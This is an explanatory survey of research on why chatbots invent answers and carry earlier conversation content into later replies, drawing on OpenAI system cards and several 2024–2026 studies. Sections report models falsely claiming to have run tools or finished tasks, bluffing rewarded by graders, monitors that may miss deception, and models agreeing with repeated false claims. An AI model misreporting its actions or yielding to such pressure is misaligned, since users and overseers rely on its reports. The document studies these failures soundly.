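OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and tested its models on the questions. In *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025), the company reported that its earlier reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

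OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical report on the model's safety tests, gives the same results, rounded, alongside results from two related tests. The figures are the percentages of replies that OpenAI classed as deceptive.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Web research with a broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't remove | 47% | 17% |

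OpenAI uses "deception" for a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. The term needn't imply an intent to mislead. The company also acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had finished tasks when it hadn't, and fabricated past experiences.

OpenAI says this happens because reinforcement learning can reward a bluff that the grader doesn't catch, much as ordinary benchmarks reward guessing. To discourage bluffing, the company trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for saying so. For these tasks, OpenAI switched off tools, made them return error codes or deleted important parts of users' requests.

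The large drop in invented answers would be expected if the reward was a cause. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, and the tests closely resemble the new training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that are unanswerable, lack information or rest on false premises, GPT-5 recognised 53% of the cases that called for abstention, compared with 44% for o3, a much smaller improvement than on the missing images.

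A later model lost part of this gain. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than previous models to make up answers about missing images, partly because some questions required a strict format, such as "Only output an integer". A model can't follow that instruction and also say that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow it. The December test counted any attempt to answer, while the August one counted replies classed as deceptive, so their scores may not be comparable.

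Such failures are less frequent in ordinary use, where most requests aren't missing an image. OpenAI used automated monitors to read the models' private reasoning in large samples of ChatGPT traffic. The monitors flagged 4.8% of o3's responses, 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses and 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's. The flagged responses included false reports of which tools had run or what they had returned, and false claims to be working in the background. They also included fabricated facts and overconfident answers, so the rates cover more than invented inputs and actions. Because the monitors look for deception in the reasoning, they may also miss inventions that leave no trace there.

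OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes a similar check on replayed conversations. One of its categories is using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI uses the results mainly to spot large setbacks before release. The card also reports that GPT-5.4 asks for much less context than GPT-5.2 in conversations about health, and is worse at asking when information may be missing. A model that doesn't ask about a missing symptom has to either work without it or assume something, so asking fewer questions doesn't always lead to invented details.

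### Why a failed upload can go unnoticed

If a user writes "Summarise the attached rota" but the upload fails and the software adds no error message, the model receives only a request that implies there is a rota. In the text that models learn from, a summary usually follows such a request, so a summary is a likely continuation. The request may also contain enough detail to make an invented summary convincing, such as a file name, a month or the names of a few colleagues.

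Uploads can fail in several ways without the user noticing. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to the chatbot Claude, lists scanned pages with no readable text, files cut off at a length limit and links that require a login. The list is plausible, but it doesn't show how common these failures are. A file cut off halfway is a particular problem because the chatbot can describe the first half accurately and invent the rest.

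Suppose the shop worker uploads a rota, the upload fails, and the worker asks who is on duty on Saturday. An invented answer such as "Tom" looks like a correct one, and the worker has little reason to check it because they asked in order to avoid searching the rota. "I can't see a rota" is the only grounded reply, but it looks like a failure. If the worker had also written "Reply with a name only", that instruction would have ruled out the grounded reply, as in the test with integers.

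The essay suggests that software should report what it has read and that answers should quote their source. The model could also invent a quotation, but the worker could search the rota for it. A report from the upload software, such as the number of pages or characters passed to the model, is a better safeguard against a missing file because it doesn't rely on the model to detect the problem. If the file were missing, the worker would see a count of zero before the chatbot named anyone.

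## How does an earlier task get into a later answer in the same chat?

A failed upload leaves a model with too little text to answer from, but the thank-you note to Tom went wrong because the finished spreadsheet was still in the conversation. Researchers study this kind of failure mainly by changing or removing earlier turns and checking whether the later answer improves.

### Switching tasks

In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) tested whether a finished task affects the answer to an unrelated question. They gave a model six questions from one task, each with its answer, and then one question from another task. For example, the six might be film reviews to label as positive or negative, followed by a multiple-choice question in abstract algebra. The researchers filled in the correct answers to the first six, so the history contained no mistakes for the model to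 copy. Ideally, the model would answer the algebra question as it would in a new chat.

The table shows how much accuracy on the algebra questions changed, as a percentage of each model's accuracy without any history.

| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | −10% | −8% | −19% | −23% |
| Classifying film reviews | +2% | −9% | −13% | +12% |
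| Answering questions about tweets | −14% | −8% | −12% | −8% |
| More algebra (no switch) | +16% | 0% | −1% | +33% |

Most switches lowered accuracy, but some of the figures are very uncertain. GPT-3.5's 10% fall, for example, has a margin of error of 11 points either way. The same film reviews also lowered Llama's accuracy and raised Mistral's. But when the final task was to classify a film review, eleven of the twelve switches changed accuracy by less than 3%, and the other lowered Llama's by 5%.

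Gupta and colleagues found no correlation between the length of the earlier answers and the loss of accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that six very short answers teach a model to answer an algebra question without working it out. They also had language models rank how different the tasks were, but these rankings predicted the loss only weakly. They concluded that the effect depends on both the model and the pair of tasks, and did not identify the cause.

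They also measured how far the history moves a model away from the answer it would otherwise give:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(r^* \mid u)}{P(r^* \mid u, h)}\right]$$

Here $u$ is the new question, $h$ is the history and $r^*$ is the model's most probable answer without the history. A positive $\tau$ means the history makes this answer less probable. Developers can calculate $\tau$ without knowing the correct answer, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. On algebra, Llama's highest $\tau$ by far (31.5) came after six other algebra questions, which hardly changed the model's accuracy.

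These models are long out of date, and a lower algebra score doesn't show that anything about films got into the answer. The study does show that a chat history can make later answers worse even when every answer in it is correct.

### Early mistakes that persist

The model's own replies, including its mistakes, make up much of the history in a real chat. Laban and colleagues studied this with a set of tests called Lost in Conversation. As Huang, Choshen and colleagues describe in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), the tests took questions that a user would normally ask in one message, split them into pieces and revealed one piece per message. The models did much worse than when they got the whole question at once. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) gives the average drop as 39% across 15 models, in conversations of only about eight turns.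 Laban and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to models making assumptions about missing information and attempting a full solution too early. The early attempt then stayed in the conversation and influenced later replies.

Huang and colleagues repeated this with 103 of the mathematics problems. They also ran a version that kept all the user's messages but replaced each of the model's own replies with a placeholder. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, so splitting the question up was not the only cause of the drop.

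In one problem, John cuts up an 80-foot tree and sells the planks. When the user had given only the height, Qwen3-4B assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated its volume. It built each later step on the previous result and concluded that John makes $97.80. The right answer is $96, which the model gave when its earlier replies were hidden from it. The model had got the volume slightly wrong (44.2 cubic feet instead of 43.6), and the error remained in every later figure. The invented diameter alone should not have changed the answer, because it cancels out when you divide the usable wood by the size of a log.

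GPT-5.2 made a different mistake in a problem about tea at a party. The user first said that four students drank 1.5 quarts each and 10 quarts were left, and GPT-5.2 calculated that there had been 4 gallons at the start. The user then added that 16 students drank 2 quarts each. GPT-5.2 replaced the first group with the second instead of adding them together, and answered 10.5 gallons instead of 12. It apparently treated the new message as a correction because it had already given a final answer.

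In both problems, the user was still on the same task. An early mistake can persist in the same way after the task changes, but the model should then also be able to detect that most of the history is no longer relevant.

### Recognising a change of topic

Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, tested whether models can do this. They joined the opening of one conversation to the opening of another, so they knew exactly where the topic changed. The conversations came from TopiOCQA, a collection of factual questions based on Wikipedia, and MSC, a collection of casual chats between people playing characters.

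For each user message, a model had to write a short answer, label the message and list the earlier messages that were relevant to it. The label was "pivot" for a new topic and "refine" for a continuation. At a pivot the list should be empty, because everything before it came from a different conversation. The *over-carry rate* is the share of pivots at which it isn't:

$$\text{OC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \mathbf{1}\{|\hat{G}_t| > 0\}$$

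where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of pivots and $\hat{G}_t$ is the model's list of relevant earlier messages at pivot $t$. In another version, the researchers put a cue phrase such as "switching gears" before the first message on the new topic.

| Model | TopiOCQA, no cue | MSC, no cue | MSC, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.882 | 0.945 | 0.927 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.446 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
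| Phi-4 | 0.002 | 0.248 | 0.224 |
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.006 | 0.109 | 0.051 |
| o3 | 0.003 | 0.309 | 0.176 |

On factual questions, Llama listed an old message at 88% of topic changes, while o3 did so at 0.3%. On the casual chats, o3's rate rose to 31%. The cue phrase cut that rate nearly in half but hardly changed Llama's.

Models that labelled a topic change correctly didn't always drop the old topic. GPT-4o-mini was better than most of the models at labelling pivots in the casual chats, yet it listed an old message at every one. A low over-carry rate isn't always a sign of good judgement, because the rate counts only pivots, and a model that always returned an empty list would get a perfect score. Phi-4's rate was close to zero on the factual questions, but its labelling scores imply that it mistook many ordinary follow-ups for new topics, although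 the researchers describe it as missing real ones.

Most models also got worse at detecting a topic change the later it came in the conversation. Over-carry showed no such trend.

The casual chats are harder to judge because the user is still the same person after changing the subject, so some earlier messages remain relevant. If a user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a cake recipe, the allergy still matters. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the second conversation as a new character.

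The over-carry rate also measures which messages a model selects, and the researchers didn't grade the answers. A model might list an old message and still answer well, or list nothing and still be influenced by the old messages, since they remain in its context. The chats were artificial and the models are now old, so the figures don't show how often current chatbots carry earlier material into their answers.

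### How much history do real chats need?

Huang and colleagues used 350 real conversations, each with five to ten exchanges, from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. GPT-5 classified every user message after the first. It classified 36.4% as self-contained, such as a request to describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback on an earlier reply ("Use Python instead of Java"), and 33.1% referred to earlier turns without specific feedback ("Reflect on your response"). The request for a note to Tom would count as self-contained.

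The researchers then had four models answer the messages with five different amounts of history. GPT-5 compared each reply with the one written from the full conversation, for quality and for staying on topic. The table shows how many of the four models gave replies comparable to the full-conversation ones.

| What the model received besides the current message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
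| The full conversation | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| User messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages, with placeholders for the replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Summaries worked best, and the judge often preferred replies based on them to replies based on the full conversation. Summaries also made the models' replies about 25% shorter, so the judge may sometimes have favored them for being shorter.

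The earlier replies in this comparison came from the original chats, not from the tested models. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, the placeholders did better. In that test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better without their own replies than with them. One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's judgements and agreed with over 90% of them on both measures.

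### Context pollution in GPT-5.2's replies

Huang and colleagues use the term *context pollution* for errors, hallucinations or habits of style that spread from a model's earlier replies to later ones. To see how common it is, they had GPT-5.2 answer the user messages in 150 WildChat conversations, with the full history each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked the 729 replies for context pollution, with instructions to flag only clearly harmful or incorrect cases. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%), which came from 59 conversations (39.3%).

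| Type | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Intent override | The reply follows an earlier story, assumption or task instead of the current request | 39 |
| Code carryover | Wrong code returns, or code in a language the user has abandoned | 30 |
| Factual hallucination carryover | A false statement from an earlier reply returns as a fact | 27 |
| Reasoning trace carryover | A wordy pattern of reasoning or a habit of style returns, often stronger | 6 |
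| Formula carryover | A formula returns where it is wrong or doesn't apply | 1 |

The cases in the table add up to 103, one fewer than the paper's total.

The best-known example in the paper is a programming bug. A user asked GPT-5.2 to plot some data with UMAP, a method for showing complicated data on a flat chart. GPT-5.2's code measured differences between data points with a setting called Jaccard distance. Later the user asked for t-SNE, a similar method, and GPT-5.2's new code kept the Jaccard setting. Huang and colleagues say the t-SNE software can't use this setting. When its earlier replies were hidden, GPT-5.2 left the setting out.

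Jaccard distance suits yes-or-no data like the user's, and the new code changed another setting to fit it, so GPT-5.2 may have kept it deliberately. The model also needed the earlier request to interpret "Use TSNE instead", which doesn't specify what to plot, but it didn't need every detail of how it had made the earlier plot.

An invented detail can even survive a correction. GPT-5.2 wrote code for an Android chart that loaded parts of a software library from locations that don't exist. When the user said this was wrong and supplied the proper commands, GPT-5.2 agreed and adopted the commands but kept the invented locations. In another chat, Qwen3 wrote a paper on novels with child narrators and included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which both have adult narrators. When the user then supplied an essay that mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract of it, Qwen3 put both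 books in the abstract.

Some examples have more than one possible explanation. When a user gave GPT-5.2 a link to an economics paper by Mian and Sufi, the model attributed the paper to Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model had used work by those three in an earlier reply. But it might also have guessed the names from its training, as it might in a new chat.

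The code and factual categories include errors that persist within a single task, so the 14.3% is not a rate of carryover between tasks. Intent override, the type closest to the column D mistake, accounts for about 5% of the replies and also includes such cases. The count also depends on one judge model. The researchers reviewed some of its decisions by hand but don't say how often it was wrong.

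### Did the earlier replies cause the errors?

A long context might make a model less accurate whatever it contains. Huang and colleagues tested this on the 96 replies flagged for the three most common types. They kept the user's messages but replaced all the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, using Wikipedia passages or, for the code cases, random Python code. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and the same judge found no pollution in any of the 96 new replies.

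The result suggests that the content of the replies matters, not just their length. But a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and these 96 were chosen because something had gone wrong. Some of the errors would probably have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the same history. Huang and colleagues don't report trying this, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the replacement text.

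Chance is unlikely to explain all of it. On average, the judge flagged about one reply in seven. If the 96 cases were only as error-prone as average, a repeat with the original history would produce about 14 flagged replies, and the chance of getting none would be less than one in a million.

A more serious problem is that the judge had to look for errors coming from earlier replies, but the paper doesn't say whether the judge saw the original replies or the replacement text. If it saw the replacement text, it would have had almost nothing to trace an error back to, so a count near zero was likely however good or bad the new answers were. The test also didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

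In one of the new answers, GPT-5.2 apologized and wrote that its earlier replies "were unrelated garbage text". The control tokens marked the Wikipedia passages as the assistant's own messages, and the model treated them that way. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may give extra weight to text in the assistant's turns.

*Agentic Context Management* includes an experiment with the missing control. The researchers took 111 passages from assistant replies in 30 Lost in Conversation chats. For each passage, they generated the final answer many times with it and many times without it, changing nothing else, and compared the accuracy. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average. But for 16 passages, removal changed accuracy by at least 25 points in one direction or the other, compared with about 9 expected by chance. A minority of passages therefore seem to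 have real effects, some harmful and some helpful. Because chance alone would produce about 9 changes that large even with repeated attempts, a comparison without them can easily mislead.

The same researchers found that a model's earlier replies can mislead a second model that checks them. Their system uses a separate model, the analyser, to work out what the user wants. In one version the analyser saw only the user's messages, and in another it also saw the assistant's replies. Both versions added the analysis to the conversation before the assistant answered.

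| | Mathematics | Code | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| Analyser sees only the user's messages | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| Analyser also sees the assistant's replies | 40% | 11% | 8% |

Telling the analyser to rely only on what the user had said didn't close the gap. The exact figures are unreliable because each test was run once, on a small set of problems that the researchers had chosen because the assistant often failed them. In a related test, nearly half of the analyser's outputs for mathematics already contained the answer, and there was no gain in the rest. The code and database results don't have this problem.

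None of these experiments explains how a particular phrase such as "column D" gets from one reply into another. Words already in the context tend to become more likely to appear again, an effect researchers have studied separately.

### Changing the history

If earlier replies cause errors, removing or correcting them should reduce the errors. The simplest test is to replace the replies with summaries. In one of Huang and colleagues' chats, a user had been working on a function for a table of testimonies, then asked for a different function to split up Hebrew text. With the full history, the model rebuilt the old function in a reply of over 21,000 characters. With one-sentence summaries, it wrote the requested function in about 5,000 characters. The summary mentioned the old function but included none of its code.

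A summary can also preserve the problem. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested model-written summaries meant to shorten the history while keeping its content. On 107 database problems from Lost in Conversation, accuracy was 56.1% with the full history, 53.3% with the compressed version, and 47.7% when the history was compressed in two steps per turn. None of these differences was statistically significant. In 340 summaries, the compressing model never pointed out an error by the assistant. If a wrong assumption lowers accuracy, a shorter statement of it should too, so this fits the idea that content matters more than length.

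The system in that paper, called AC3, also checks the assistant's earlier work against the request, which the analyser works out from the user's messages. In the version called Reset, if the system finds a problem, it replaces the conversation with a statement of the request, a list of what the assistant got right and the latest user message. On the same 107 problems, Reset scored 75.7%, compared with 69.2% for just removing the assistant's replies, so a clear restatement of the request may help as well. On 100 programming problems, Reset raised accuracy from 83% to 92%.

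Another version, Augment, adds the same analysis but leaves the old replies in place. Comparing it with Reset shows whether the old replies still do harm once the model has a correct account of the request. In single runs on the small sets of hard problems, Reset scored 16 points higher than Augment on database queries and 5 points higher on code, but 5 points lower on mathematics. This is some evidence, though not very strong, that the old replies still do harm.

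On real WildChat conversations, a GPT-5-mini judge chose Reset's reply over one based on the full history in 83.5% of comparisons. But three other judge models chose replies generated by omitting the assistant's earlier replies from the history over Reset's. The Lost in Conversation results are more reliable because software can check the answers to those problems.

Huang and colleagues tried to keep the history only when it was useful. They trained a small classifier to predict whether GPT-5 would prefer a reply based on the full history, using features such as the length of the conversation and the meaning of the latest message. When the classifier predicted that it wouldn't, the system removed all the assistant's earlier replies. This kept over 99% of the performance of always using the full history, with 87% of the tokens. But the classifier predicted poorly, scoring 0.61 on a scale where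 1 is perfect, and no single feature had a statistically significant effect. The results show that a chatbot can often do without its earlier replies, but the filter can't pick out the ones that cause errors.

Users could also correct the history themselves. In *Mutable Transcripts*, Barry and Hines (2026) built a chat program that lets users request changes to the whole conversation. Someone who asked about Ireland's economy but meant Iceland's can type the correction, and a model rewrites the earlier questions and answers as if the user had asked about Iceland. An ordinary chat would keep the Irish figures and add the correction below them.

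Seventeen people tried both kinds of chat on three tasks. They rated the editable version higher for clarity and ease of use, and were more confident that the chatbot would follow their corrections. Barry and Hines also compared three pairs of sample conversations. In the ordinary versions, an average of 71% of the tokens belonged to turns that a later correction had replaced.

The study didn't test whether the chatbot's later answers were more accurate, so it provides little evidence about the cause of carryover. Fifteen of the participants worked in technology, and they could see which version they were using. Some complained that rewriting had removed useful information. Because a model does the rewriting, it could also introduce new errors into a history that the user now assumes is correct.

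### When the history is needed

Every method that removes old replies to prevent carryover risks removing something the next answer needs, which can lead the model to invent details. In one of Huang and colleagues' chats, a user asked for citations and then wrote, "The second one is not working." Without the earlier reply, the model can't identify which citation the user means. It could reply with a question, or it could invent a second citation and explain what was wrong with it.

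The AC3 researchers also found that, on WildChat, leaving out the assistant's earlier replies helped with self-contained requests and specific feedback, but hurt when users continued from a reply without saying exactly what they meant.

The damage was much greater when the chatbot had to use tools. In tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service agent runs checks to fix a caller's phone problem, and the results of those checks appear only in the assistant's turns. The table shows the average score over three runs of 19 tasks. Gated Reset is a version of Reset that leaves the first turns alone and limits the number of resets.

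| Model | Full history | Assistant's turns removed | Gated Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2% | 0% | 57.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78.9% | 0% | 71.9% |

When its own turns were removed, the agent repeated the same checks until it ran out of steps. Gated Reset avoided this but never did better than keeping the full history, and the differences between the two were small enough to be chance.

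Reset can't reliably separate good material from bad. When the researchers inserted one false statement and one true one into a conversation, Reset removed the false one 97.6% of the time but usually removed the true one too. It kept five of the 66 natural passages they could trace. Reset works when the user's messages contain everything the task requires, because it can then rebuild the request from them.

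The shop worker can apply the same test before asking for the thank-you note. The note needs Tom's name and the fact that he covered a shift, and both fit in one message, so the worker can start a new chat and lose nothing. An app that stores memories might still bring in something from the old chat. If the worker wanted to thank Tom for finding a mistake in the spreadsheet, the worker would also need to describe the mistake in the new chat.

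## Why does earlier text make its own words more likely to recur?

The note to Tom mentioned column D while the spreadsheet was still in the conversation, and the model later used those words again. Part of the explanation is that models routinely copy from their context, mostly with good results. Researchers have traced some of this copying to particular attention heads.

### Continuing a pattern

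Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight and passes on information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and different heads weight different tokens heavily.

Some attention heads, called *induction heads*, continue a pattern already in the text. If B followed A earlier and A comes up again, an induction head makes B more likely. According to *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), Elhage, Olsson and others found these heads in tiny two-layer models. If the text contains a meaningless string such as "Category 40 ids node struction" and later repeats "Category 40 ids node", the model predicts "struction". It can't have memorised such a string in training, so it must be copying from the context. Other researchers later found induction heads in Llama 3 8B.

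This kind of copying helps a model spell names consistently. Suppose a letter concerns a Ms Okonkwo-Hale, whose name takes up several tokens. Once the model has written the first token of the name, it can copy the rest from the earlier text. Copying also helps a model follow examples. If a user supplies three product descriptions with the same labels in the same order, the model can write a fourth to match.

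An induction head could also have produced part of the faulty note. If the spreadsheet chat contained "the totals in column D" several times, the head would make "column D" likely once the note contained "the totals in". But this doesn't explain why a thank-you note mentioned the totals at all.

### Contextual entrainment

Niu and colleagues found that a model gives higher scores to tokens that have already appeared in its context, whether or not they are relevant. This kind of copying, which they call *contextual entrainment*, doesn't need a repeated lead-in. To test for it, they asked models to complete simple facts after some other text, using questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", where the expected answer is "orange".

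| Condition | Text before the question | Distracting token |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

They compared the distracting token's logit with and without the added text, in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The added text raised the logit in every model, even when it was a single random word. These tokens typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the added text could make them 10 to 100 times as probable. A word that goes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 will still hardly ever appear in the output, so entrainment often makes no visible difference.

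Added text can even help a model answer correctly. Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". When the same prompt followed a sentence about the main language of Russia, the model's top choices included "Spanish".

False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" as the location of Greece by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". This differs from the conflict between document and training in the museum notice example, because the false statement about Japan doesn't contradict anything the model learned about Greece. Niu and colleagues conclude that meaning affects how strongly a model copies, but they don't know how it does so. An invented detail in an early reply might therefore recur more easily than a true one, although they tested single sentences,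 not chats.

### Tokyo as the capital of China

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, use this prompt as an example:

> The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is

The first sentence is true, but it has no bearing on the question. To measure its effect, they take the difference between the logits of the right and the distracting answer,

$$M = \ell(\text{Beijing}) - \ell(\text{Tokyo})$$

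and calculate how far this margin falls when the sentence about Japan is present.

Suppose the margin is 8 without that sentence, which makes "Beijing" about 3,000 times as probable as "Tokyo". In Llama 3.1 8B, the margin fell by an average of 3.92 for a group of relations that includes capitals. A fall of that size would leave a margin of 4.08, making "Beijing" only 59 times as probable, but the model would still almost always choose it. If the margin had started at 3, the same fall would have made "Tokyo" more probable. Entrainment is therefore most likely to cause a mistake when the model only slightly prefers the right answer.

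The average covers only cases in which the model initially preferred the right answer and the margin fell by at least 0.5. Such cases made up 92% of the tests in this group, but only 49% of the tests about attributes such as colour and size.

Induction heads may also contribute here, because "Tokyo" followed "is" in the first sentence and the second sentence has just reached "is" again. Induction heads can't explain the effect of a single random word, because the words before it aren't repeated.

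### Switching heads off

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached an on/off switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They then used an automatic search, similar to the one for the circuit that affects answering and abstaining, to find a small set of heads whose removal would put the right answer further ahead of the distracting one. For capital cities, the search found 36 heads.

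In one test, the prompt stated that the capital of Germany was Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. Llama ranked "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth among possible next tokens. With the 36 heads turned off, the two words fell to 53rd and 68th. "Berlin" doesn't appear in the prompt, so these heads do more than favour words already in the prompt.

Across all the capital-city tests, the distracting token ranked about 1,757th on average without the added sentence and 38th with it. Switching off the heads moved it back to about 1,290th. The right capital ranked first throughout, so the intervention had no wrong answers to correct. Accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by at most about 3%.

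### Shared or separate heads?

The search found a different set of heads for each relation, from 30 heads for a country's language to 110 for the company that makes a product. Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to each relation. If they were entirely specific, a developer would need a separate fix for every kind of fact that comes up in a chat.

Zheng and Shi tested this with 19 relations in four families, such as part–whole relations (a wheel and a car) and categories (a sparrow and a bird). They found 80 heads for each relation, then switched them off while testing other relations. The table shows how much switching off the heads recovered of the margin lost to the distracting sentence.

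| Where the search found the heads | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| The same relation | 140% |
| Another relation in the same family | 96% |
| A relation in a different family | 84% |
| A mixture of all the relations | 146% |
| Nowhere (80 random heads) | −9% |

Heads found by searching on one relation recovered most of the loss on unrelated relations, which would be surprising if each relation had its own mechanism. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation set. But among the single-relation sets, the one from the relation being tested still worked best, so Zheng and Shi propose a shared core with additions for particular families and relations. They found a similar pattern in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

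A recovery above 100% means the right answer ended up further ahead than it had been without the distracting sentence. Setting a head's output to zero is a crude change, because the rest of the model never normally runs that way. Zheng and Shi therefore also tried a gentler change, in which they recorded the heads' outputs on the question alone and substituted them when the distracting sentence was present. Doing this with the shared heads recovered 60% of the loss, compared with 6.5% for heads that the searches rarely found. The remaining 40% of the loss must come through other heads.

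Switching off the shared heads didn't reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary facts, while switching off the sets for single relations lowered it by about 4 percentage points on average. Without the shared heads, the model did somewhat worse on a test where it had to learn made-up associations from examples in the prompt. The right answer was among its top ten choices 61% of the time, down from 67%, although it came first as often as before. Harmful and useful copying may therefore rely on some of the same heads.

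### From words to sentences

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models to see whether whole sentences also become more likely to recur. For a sentence $c$ of $n$ tokens, placed before a question $q$, they calculated

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log P(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log P(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\right]$$

When a sentence was already in the prompt, the log-probability of each of its tokens rose by an average of 2.02 across the base and chat versions of three models, making each token about 7.5 times as probable. At that rate, a six-token sentence becomes about 180,000 times as probable, though its original probability may be close to zero.

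The formula scores each token given the earlier words of its sentence, $c_{<i}$. In "Paris is part of France", for example, it scores "France" after "Paris is part of", where an induction head would raise its probability. The measure therefore combines ordinary pattern-copying with the effect that Niu and colleagues found for isolated words.

The effect was only slightly weaker in larger models. In Alibaba's Qwen3 series, it fell from 3.91 (about 50 times per token) in the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 (about 29 times) in the one with 32 billion. For false statements, it rose slightly with size. Larger models also gave a bigger boost to sentences that were merely similar in topic or style to the one in the prompt. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models rely less on the exact words and more on a general representation of the text. If so, carryover may be harder to spot in a large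 model's output, because it needn't reuse any of the earlier wording.

They also let the models answer freely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the chat versions.

| Text before the question | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| A true statement about something else | 74.3 | 73.0 | 81.4 |
| A false statement about the subject of the question | 69.0 | 55.3 | 64.6 |
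| The model's own earlier answer | 53.2 | 80.8 | 82.8 |

The base versions did worse. The base Gemma's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 7.6% when a true but irrelevant statement came first. Training a model to chat evidently reduces the problem, though the scores don't show how many of the wrong answers repeated the statement.

Liu and Chu built their own set of shared heads from those selected in at least half of their 16 relation-specific searches. These made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads, and switching them off roughly halved the sentence-level effect. On average across all six versions, switching them off recovered only 3.8 of the 16.8 percentage points of accuracy lost to an irrelevant statement. The chat versions recovered a larger share, 5.4 of 9.2 points for Gemma and 4.5 of 5.1 for Llama.

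Unlike Zheng and Shi, Liu and Chu found that heads chosen for one relation worked much better than shared ones and removed almost the whole effect. To choose shared heads, Liu and Chu kept only those that many separate searches had in common, while Zheng and Shi ran a new search on mixed examples and always took 80 heads, or about 8% of the total.

### Repeating a false claim fifty times

Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues studied repetition within chats in *Fallibility, Persuadability, and Correctability of Large Language Models Under Sustained Conversational Misinformation Pressure* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026). They repeated each of 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", up to 50 times in a chat with each of seven models.

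Financial Express reports that GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. In 34 of the 100 chats, it switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim. It affirmed the false claim in 12.3% of all its replies, compared with less than 1% for GPT-4o and 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All seven models tested are now old.

Entrainment could explain why GPT-3.5 accepted more claims over time, but so could sycophancy, which the researchers also discuss. Each time the model rejected a claim, its rejection stayed in the chat along with the user's words, so a model that simply continued the pattern of its own replies would have kept rejecting that claim.

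In another experiment, the researchers argued with the models instead of repeating the claim, using 33 messages ranging from calm disagreement to insults. GPT-3.5's rate of agreement fell to 2.6%, according to Inc. Russia. This fits the idea that exact repetition matters, but insults also differ from plain statements in other ways. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% to 22.2%, although Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* notes that the model's sarcasm made some replies hard to classify.

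The researchers then showed each model its mistaken replies in new chats and asked it to reconsider. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their mistakes, while GPT-3.5 corrected 32% of its mistakes. A lack of knowledge therefore can't easily explain the first four models' mistakes, and something in the original chats probably contributed. But asking a model to reconsider also gives it a hint that its reply was wrong.

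### Replies and goals

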